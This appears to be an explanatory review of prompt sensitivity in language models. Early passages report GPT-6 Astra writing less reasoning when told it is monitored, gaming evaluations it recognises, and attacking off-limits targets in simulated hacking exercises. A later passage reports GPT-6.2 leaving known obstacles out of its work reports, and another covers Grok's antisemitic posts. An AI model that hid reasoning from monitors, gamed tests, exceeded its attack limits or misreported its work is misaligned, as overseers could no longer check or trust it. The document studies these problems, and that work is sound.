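OpenAI tested the effect of telling GPT-6 Astra that someone was monitoring its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Financial Express reports that the model then sometimes wrote substantially less reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote only commands and no reasoning. When researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, its behaviour became even harder to monitor.

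The second change tells the model to hide its reasoning, so a model that does so is following instructions. The first only tells the model about a monitor, so it is more worrying if the model then writes less, although shorter reasoning could have an innocent cause, such as an attempt to be tidy for a reader.

Judging by the same tests, prompts now have much more influence over how models reason. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. Financial Express reports that when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI sees this as a drawback because a model that can change its reasoning on request can also leave out what a monitor would need to see.

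Models can also recognise a test without being told. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test is *oversight gaming*. OpenAI looks for both in the chain of thought, so it can miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that down. In a correction six days after release, the company added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The system card for the next release, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

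A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects a grade, or attack more freely because it expects no victims. In AISI's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed signs of a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may have led to some of the attacks, but they remain concerned about the rest.

The comparison between 52% and 8% is also harder to interpret because a sentence listing exactly which targets are off limits may have two effects. It makes the rule clear, but the model may also infer from it that the exercise is about following the rule. Researchers could separate these effects by running four versions of the exercise, combining the short and the explicit rule with a more and a less realistic setting. If the explicit rule worked equally well in both settings, it would be more likely to work outside a test.

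### Reworded medical questions

In medicine, the concern is that a harmless rewording could change advice about a patient. Alkaeed (2026) tested this in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, using questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions. The five models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medical text: BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. Each model received 100 randomly chosen questions in each of three conditions: the original wording, changed words (such as "pyrexia" for "fever"), and changed sentence structure.

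The main result is a response rate, which the paper defines as the share of responses that are valid:

| Model | Original | Words changed | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

The models also followed instructions about the answer's format less often. The lowest rate was 90.1%, for BioBERT with changed sentences, down from 97.5% with the original wording.

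The paper's conclusion describes the response rates as accuracy, but a valid response can still be wrong, and 99% accuracy on medical exam questions would be implausibly high for a model as old as GPT-3.5. The table is better read as a measure of how often a model gave a usable reply. It doesn't show how often a new wording turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Even as a measure of usable replies, the effect is uncertain. GPT-3.5 gave about one unusable reply in 100 before the sentences changed and about six in 100 after. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. All five models got worse, but if they were tested on the same questions, one unlucky selection could have affected all of them. It is also unclear how ClinicalBERT and BioBERT produced written answers, since both are built to analyse text, not to write it,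 and Alkaeed used them without further training.

Some of the changes may also have altered the meaning of the clinical description, in which case a different answer isn't a failure. The procedure for changing sentences can replace a term with one that is only related to it. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument for doing it.

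The paper does include one example of an error that would matter. In it, a 72-year-old man with a long history of smoking has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original wording, the model chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. With different words, it still chose COPD but labelled its answer "My answer is" instead of the required "answer". With a different sentence structure, it chose pulmonary edema, fluid in the lungs.

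These two failures pose very different risks to the patient. Software might reject the answer with the wrong label, but someone would probably notice. A confident diagnosis of the wrong disease could lead to the wrong treatment, and the doctor couldn't detect the error from the answer's format. The paper's abstract also mentions wrong doses and omitted findings, but the results don't count them. To assess the risk, a study would have to score each changed answer by what would happen if a doctor followed it. It would also have to check individual questions, because answers can change while the average score stays the same.

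Irrelevant additions to a prompt may do more harm than rewording it. Alkaeed cites a 2024 study by Bolton and others in which most models handled misspellings and synonyms in clinical questions well. When the researchers added distracting sentences, performance fell by 20% for a small Llama 2 model and 38% for Mistral, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. Real medical notes are full of irrelevant details, so this second test may be closer to what a hospital system would face. All these models are several generations old, so their error rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

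### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of a few lines in a prompt changing a product's behavior is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so other users' posts become part of its prompt. On 8 July 2025, it began to praise Adolf Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). It treated a user's surname as a sign of Jewish ancestry, repeated antisemitic stereotypes, and named Hitler when someone asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem. After users complained, xAI announced the next day that it was removing posts (Burke, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, 2025).

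xAI explained the episode in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company said, a software update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which one is responsible, and blamed three lines.

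The first line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what was already in the post. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to set aside its core values in order to be engaging.

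The line about tone is the most interesting of the three because its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. It would produce a cheerful reply to a post about gardening, but under a hateful post it amounts to an instruction to write something hateful. A company that tested the line only on ordinary posts could easily have judged it harmless. Once Grok had posted a hateful reply, that reply could also become part of the thread and give the model further evidence of the tone to match.

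News reports at the time pointed to a different line. NPR reports that over the preceding weekend, xAI had added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI had also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday, the same day it disabled the chatbot.

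The timing partly supports xAI's account, since the worst posts came after the Monday night update and not right after the weekend one. But both sets of instructions were active when Grok wrote those posts, and the weekend lines may have been necessary for the effect. xAI could check this by running the same threads with each set alone, with both and with neither. It said it had done experiments, but it named the lines it blamed without giving rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each one mattered. The company also had an interest in describing the cause as an accident with old code.

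All of these lines changed what Grok was supposed to do. Without the line about tone, for example, it had no instruction to match the tone of a post. The case therefore shows how much a few words in a system prompt can change the views a model expresses and the way it treats people, but it doesn't show that the model is sensitive to paraphrase. To test that, one would have to replace "not afraid to offend" with something like "willing to offend" and see whether the posts changed.

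### Instructions meant to improve conduct

Developers can also try to improve a model's behavior with instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The system card that Zvi quotes describes both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A coding agent might fail to find a file it needed, work around the problem and report only that it had finished. A developer could add an instruction to list every obstacle.

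Measuring how much the added line helps would require comparing the rate of omissions with and without it on the same tasks. It would also help to know how often the instructed model reports trivial obstacles, since a reader could easily overlook a warning about the missing file among 40 minor ones.

Instructions written for one model don't necessarily suit the next. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guides describe GPT-5.6 as generally more concise than GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra as inclined to detailed, formatted answers, and GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models. OpenAI therefore advises developers to reconsider lines such as "be concise" when they switch models. If a model is already brief, such a line could remove details that the reader needs, perhaps including the obstacles.

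The guide also suggests wording for when an agent should ask before acting. Under this wording, the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive, or when the scope of the task changes substantially. This is much more specific than the "best judgement" reply that GPT-6 Astra received in AISI's exercises. An agent that followed it would have to stop and ask before submitting malicious code to a stranger's project. However, there were still 4 attacks in 49 runs under AISI's explicit rule, so the wording is worth testing before relying on it.

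## Attempts to predict, reduce and use the sensitivity

Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes a model do something harmful. A developer who tests 100 wordings will miss it 99% of the time, since the chance that all 100 are harmless is $0.9999^{100}$, or 0.99. After release, a million differently worded requests will include about 100 that set it off. To have a 95% chance of finding even one such wording beforehand, the developer would have to try about 30,000. (This assumes that a harmful wording works every time, and that the tests and the requests come from the same range of wordings.)

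### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer who tests 100 prompts for a rare behaviour can learn more by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce it, even if the prompt hasn't done so yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They study how the highest elicitation probability in a sample grows with the sample's size, and extrapolate to larger samples.

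Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where the constants $C$ and $k$ come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The assumption has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. In this invented example, $-\ln Q$ halves each time $n$ grows tenfold:

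| One prompt in | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

A test of 1,000 prompts covers only the first three rows, but the formula supplies the other two.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 questions about making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling.

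The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecast was too low, the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

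In an experiment closer to prompt wording, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had yet made the bad option the likelier one. They also forecast how many system prompts would lead the model to choose the bad option, and were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method.

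All this depends on the prompts in deployment resembling those in the test, but attackers adjust their prompts to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The largest simulated deployment was also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while real products answer billions of requests.

The example at the start of this section poses another problem for the method, which needs the risk to rise gradually from prompt to prompt. If one odd phrase triggers the behaviour every time and all other wordings have a practically zero probability of doing so, the ten riskiest prompts in a small test give no hint of it, and extrapolating from them will miss it. Nobody knows how often sensitivity to wording follows this pattern.

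Estimating how likely a prompt is to elicit a behavior usually takes repeated runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt 20 times. A single answer matched the majority of the 20 on whether to refuse for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it for 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. But the estimate can settle at zero when failures are rare. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 runs on average, 50 runs will include no failures about 95% of the time.

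### Estimating scores over many prompts

Most developers have a more ordinary need, which is to know how a model's test score varies with the prompt template. Testing 100 templates on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU would take 1.4 million answers. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present a method called PromptEval that collects a small part of this grid and estimates the rest. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ under template $i$ is

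$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the template and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question. With $\theta=1$, the model gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 right 27% of the time. Exam boards use the same formula to compare students who answered different questions. Better versions of PromptEval also use features of the templates, such as colons and line breaks, so that results for one template help predict results for similar ones.

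PromptEval could estimate the distribution of MMLU scores across all 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. The median was easy to estimate, but the best and worst scores needed more data. These extremes matter because Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile to represent a user who knows nothing about writing prompts and the 95th to represent an expert. The 5th percentile represents such a beginner only if the templates resemble what beginners write, and the paper leaves open how to choose them.

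The formula also assumes that a template that is better for one question is better for all of them. Sadrieh found that a fixed ranking of templates misses 54% of the variation, which contradicts this assumption. PromptEval can still estimate averages well, but it is less useful for predicting whether rewording a particular question will change the answer.

When a developer uses such scores to pick the best prompt, the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The best of them will score about 77% by luck alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction for this inflation, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

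The prompt that scores highest on a small test may not be the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed from one small test to the next, and recommends comparing prompts by the lower confidence bound of their scores. For example, a prompt that scores 80% on 50 questions has a lower bound of about 69%, while one that scores 78% on 500 questions has a lower bound of about 74%, so the second is the safer choice.

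### Training models to ignore rewording

Thinking Machines made identical prompts give identical answers by keeping the order of additions the same on every run, but rewording a prompt can still change the answer. The simplest way to reduce this sensitivity to wording is to fine-tune the model on several phrasings of each instruction.

Sadrieh examined how the phrasings interact during this training. Each phrasing yields a *gradient*, a list of the direction and size of the change to make to every parameter in the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings gave opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The phrasings still agreed far more than they would by chance. With five phrasings, about the average in this data, random directions would conflict for 94% of the parameters.

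Prompt-TIES, one of two methods in the thesis, combines the gradients differently. It works like this:

1. For a batch of examples, compute a separate gradient for each phrasing.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries. The sign of the sum decides the direction of the change.
4. Average only the entries that point in that direction.

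Suppose five phrasings give a parameter the values 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.01, and step 2 removes the 0.01. The rest add up to 1.0, so the direction is positive, and the change is the average of the three positive values, 0.4. Plain averaging of all five would give about 0.2. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random and enlarges the ones it keeps. Both methods need more memory than ordinary training because the program has to hold a gradient for every phrasing.

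Sadrieh compared these methods with ordinary training on shuffled paraphrases and with PPCL, a method that adds a *consistency loss*. This is a penalty that grows with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for two phrasings of the same example. The tests used 11 datasets of kinds that were absent from training. In the table, the first number is the average score out of 100. The second is how much the score on a single question varies between phrasings, counting only questions that the model gets right under at least one of them. (Without that condition, a model that always failed would look perfectly stable.)

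| Model | Shuffled paraphrases | Prompt-TIES | PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.2; 0.114 | 50.0; 0.067 | 52.1; 0.124 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8; 0.124 | 54.1; 0.056 | 51.1; 0.143 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8; 0.031 | 64.3; 0.026 | 65.5; 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.9; 0.033 | 55.0; 0.034 | 56.9; 0.036 |

On the two small models, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by 41% and 55% compared with shuffled paraphrases, but it also lowered the average score by 2.2 and 0.7 points. PPCL did worse than shuffled paraphrases on three of the four models. On the Llama models, it made outputs more consistent for the kinds of task it was trained on, but not for new ones.

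Another method, CoIN, trains the network to produce similar hidden states for two phrasings of the same example. Across training methods, networks whose hidden states were more similar at the end of the prompt tended to score higher. When Sadrieh changed CoIN to increase that similarity directly, it rose a great deal, but neither the scores nor the variance improved. Much research on sensitivity looks for internal quantities that correlate with stable answers, and this result is a warning that changing such a quantity may not make answers more stable.

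The gain from Prompt-TIES mostly disappeared on the larger models. Sadrieh trained those models with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, and suggests that merging gradients parameter by parameter doesn't work well with LoRA. That may be right, but the larger models differed from the small ones in both size and training method, so either difference could explain the result.

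The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. The scores above measure how many words a written answer shares with the reference answer. Sadrieh also scored the models by which of the listed options they gave the highest probability. By this measure, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by only 8% for Llama-3.2-1B and 2% for Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh prefers the first measure because people use models to write answers, not to rank given options. But a model that had really become insensitive to phrasing would probably improve on both.

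A model can give the same answer to every phrasing of a question and still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the model trained with shuffled paraphrases was least stable. The Prompt-TIES model answered four of them the same way under all seven phrasings, but at least one of those four answers was wrong.

### Asking the same thing several ways

Someone who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question in several phrasings and take the most common answer. If each of five phrasings gave the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 94% of the time.

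In practice, the errors are correlated. Hua and colleagues asked each question with 12 templates, and for 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Voting can't change the result on those. It can only help with the other 27%, and it does harm there if most of the phrasings lead to a wrong answer.

Running five phrasings also takes about five times as much computation as running one, for each query. Sadrieh points out that the underlying model stays as sensitive as before, so the problem returns as soon as the user stops voting. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as diagnoses, so it doesn't work for essays or for an email that an agent has already sent.

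### Prompts as controls

Sensitivity is also what makes prompts useful. Engineers who design autopilots ask which states they can steer a machine into, and Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ask the same about language models. Take a fixed text $x_0$, such as the first half of a sentence. An output $y$ is *reachable* with $k$ tokens if some prompt $u$ of at most that length, placed in front of $x_0$, makes the model write $y$ under greedy decoding:

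$$R_k(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k \text{ makes the model continue } u+x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}$$

The experiments cover outputs of a single token. Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and had a program search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that produced it. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b:

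| Target token | Share reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | at least 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model found most likely | at least 85% in all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's likelihood ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The first row is the least impressive, since the real next word is often the model's first choice anyway. The third is more surprising, because some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many prompt tokens as likely ones.

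These figures are minimums, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it, and the distance that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to $k$. This matches the theory that a longer text is harder to redirect, but the proof doesn't extend to a full model, which has many layers.

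Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. The 97% shows that at least one of these can usually produce a given word, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of a typical rewording or small edit. The experiments with fixed first tokens also found that producing a chosen token does not guarantee control over the text that follows. The result matters most for security, because an attacker, unlike a typical user, will search for such a prompt.

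### Prefixes in fine-tuning

A developer can also put a fixed phrase into the training data to try to change how the model behaves later. Kim and No varied the first tokens in training. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to keep stock phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a revised, well-reasoned ...", which developers normally delete from training data.

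They fine-tuned three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 examples each for maths and safety, 774 for programming and 617 for factual questions, and added one of five such phrases to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the clearest gains. When every example included a phrase, its accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 65.7% to 72.3%, and its share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 53.3% to 61.0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.0% to 51.7%, and its safety results were mixed. Effects on programming and factual questions were small or negative.

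With 300 questions in the GSM8K test, a difference of 6.7 points between two models would arise by chance about one time in 12, and the paper compares many models and proportions, which makes such a chance result more likely. On MATH-500, the same 8-billion-parameter model did best with no phrases. So the evidence that stock phrases help is weak. It is also unclear which early tokens the study changed, because the introduction describes the phrases as openings of the response, but the formula for building the training data puts them before the question.

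Training with a prefix can also have the opposite effect to what the prefix asks for. For example, a developer who wants short answers can train a model to give them even when the prompt begins by asking for long ones. The model has to change its usual behaviour a lot to fit this data, and the developer hopes its answers will then be shorter under every prompt. Researchers call this *window shifting* and tried it on GPT-4.1 with 500 training examples.

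The average effect matched the prediction. When the training answers were a quarter of the length that the prefix would normally have produced, the model's answers became about half as long. But training with a prefix was no better than ordinary fine-tuning at producing the shortest possible answers. With a prompt that asked for brevity, the best prefix shortened answers by 19%, and training without a prefix shortened them by 20%.

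The likely reason is that the training also taught the model to ignore instructions about length. The researchers measured how much the length of its answers varied between prompts asking for short answers and prompts asking for long ones, as a fraction of the average length. This fraction was 0.81 before training and 0.89 after training with no prefix, but only 0.29 after training on short answers to prompts that asked for very long ones. In a second experiment, meant to stop the model from cheating on programming tests, all the prefixes gave about the same result.

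### Which differences should count

The failure of window shifting is an example of a general difficulty. A model that ignored wording altogether would have no prompt sensitivity, but nobody could give it instructions. A developer who trains for stability therefore has to test both that the output stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when the meaning does. Most rewording studies test only the first. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the second and found too little sensitivity, since models often failed to change their answer when the country changed.

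Someone also has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. In Sadrieh's comparison, two templates are equivalent if they have the same expected answer for every example. That is reasonable for a quiz, where a rude question and a polite one should get the same answer. But when a chatbot talks to people in distress, the tone of a message may be its most important part, and a model trained to ignore tone would be worse at the job.

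Such decisions also affect the measurements. Sadrieh removed templates by hand if they seemed impossible to answer. In one, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location". Removing it was sensible because any model would have failed, and keeping such templates would have made the models look more sensitive than they are. But stricter or looser filtering would have changed the measured sensitivity of the same models.

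A prompt's wording should sometimes affect one part of a reply but not another. If someone asks about the dose of a medicine in simple, misspelled English, the dose should be the same as for a doctor who asks about the same patient. The explanation should probably be different, because the spelling is some evidence that the reader would prefer plain words. The spelling may also be evidence of the reader's education or first language, and many people would object to a model that gave them less information on that basis. A test that only checks whether the whole reply changed can't distinguish the helpful adjustment from the harmful one.

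The people who write the paraphrases and label the training data currently make most of these decisions. Users and the companies that build on a model have their own interests, which can conflict. A company may want its system prompt to outweigh anything a user types, while the user may want a plain request for more detail to override a line such as "be concise". A developer could at least state which changes to a prompt should leave which features of a reply the same, for example that misspellings must never affect a dose. Outsiders could then test whether the model behaves as stated and debate whether it should.
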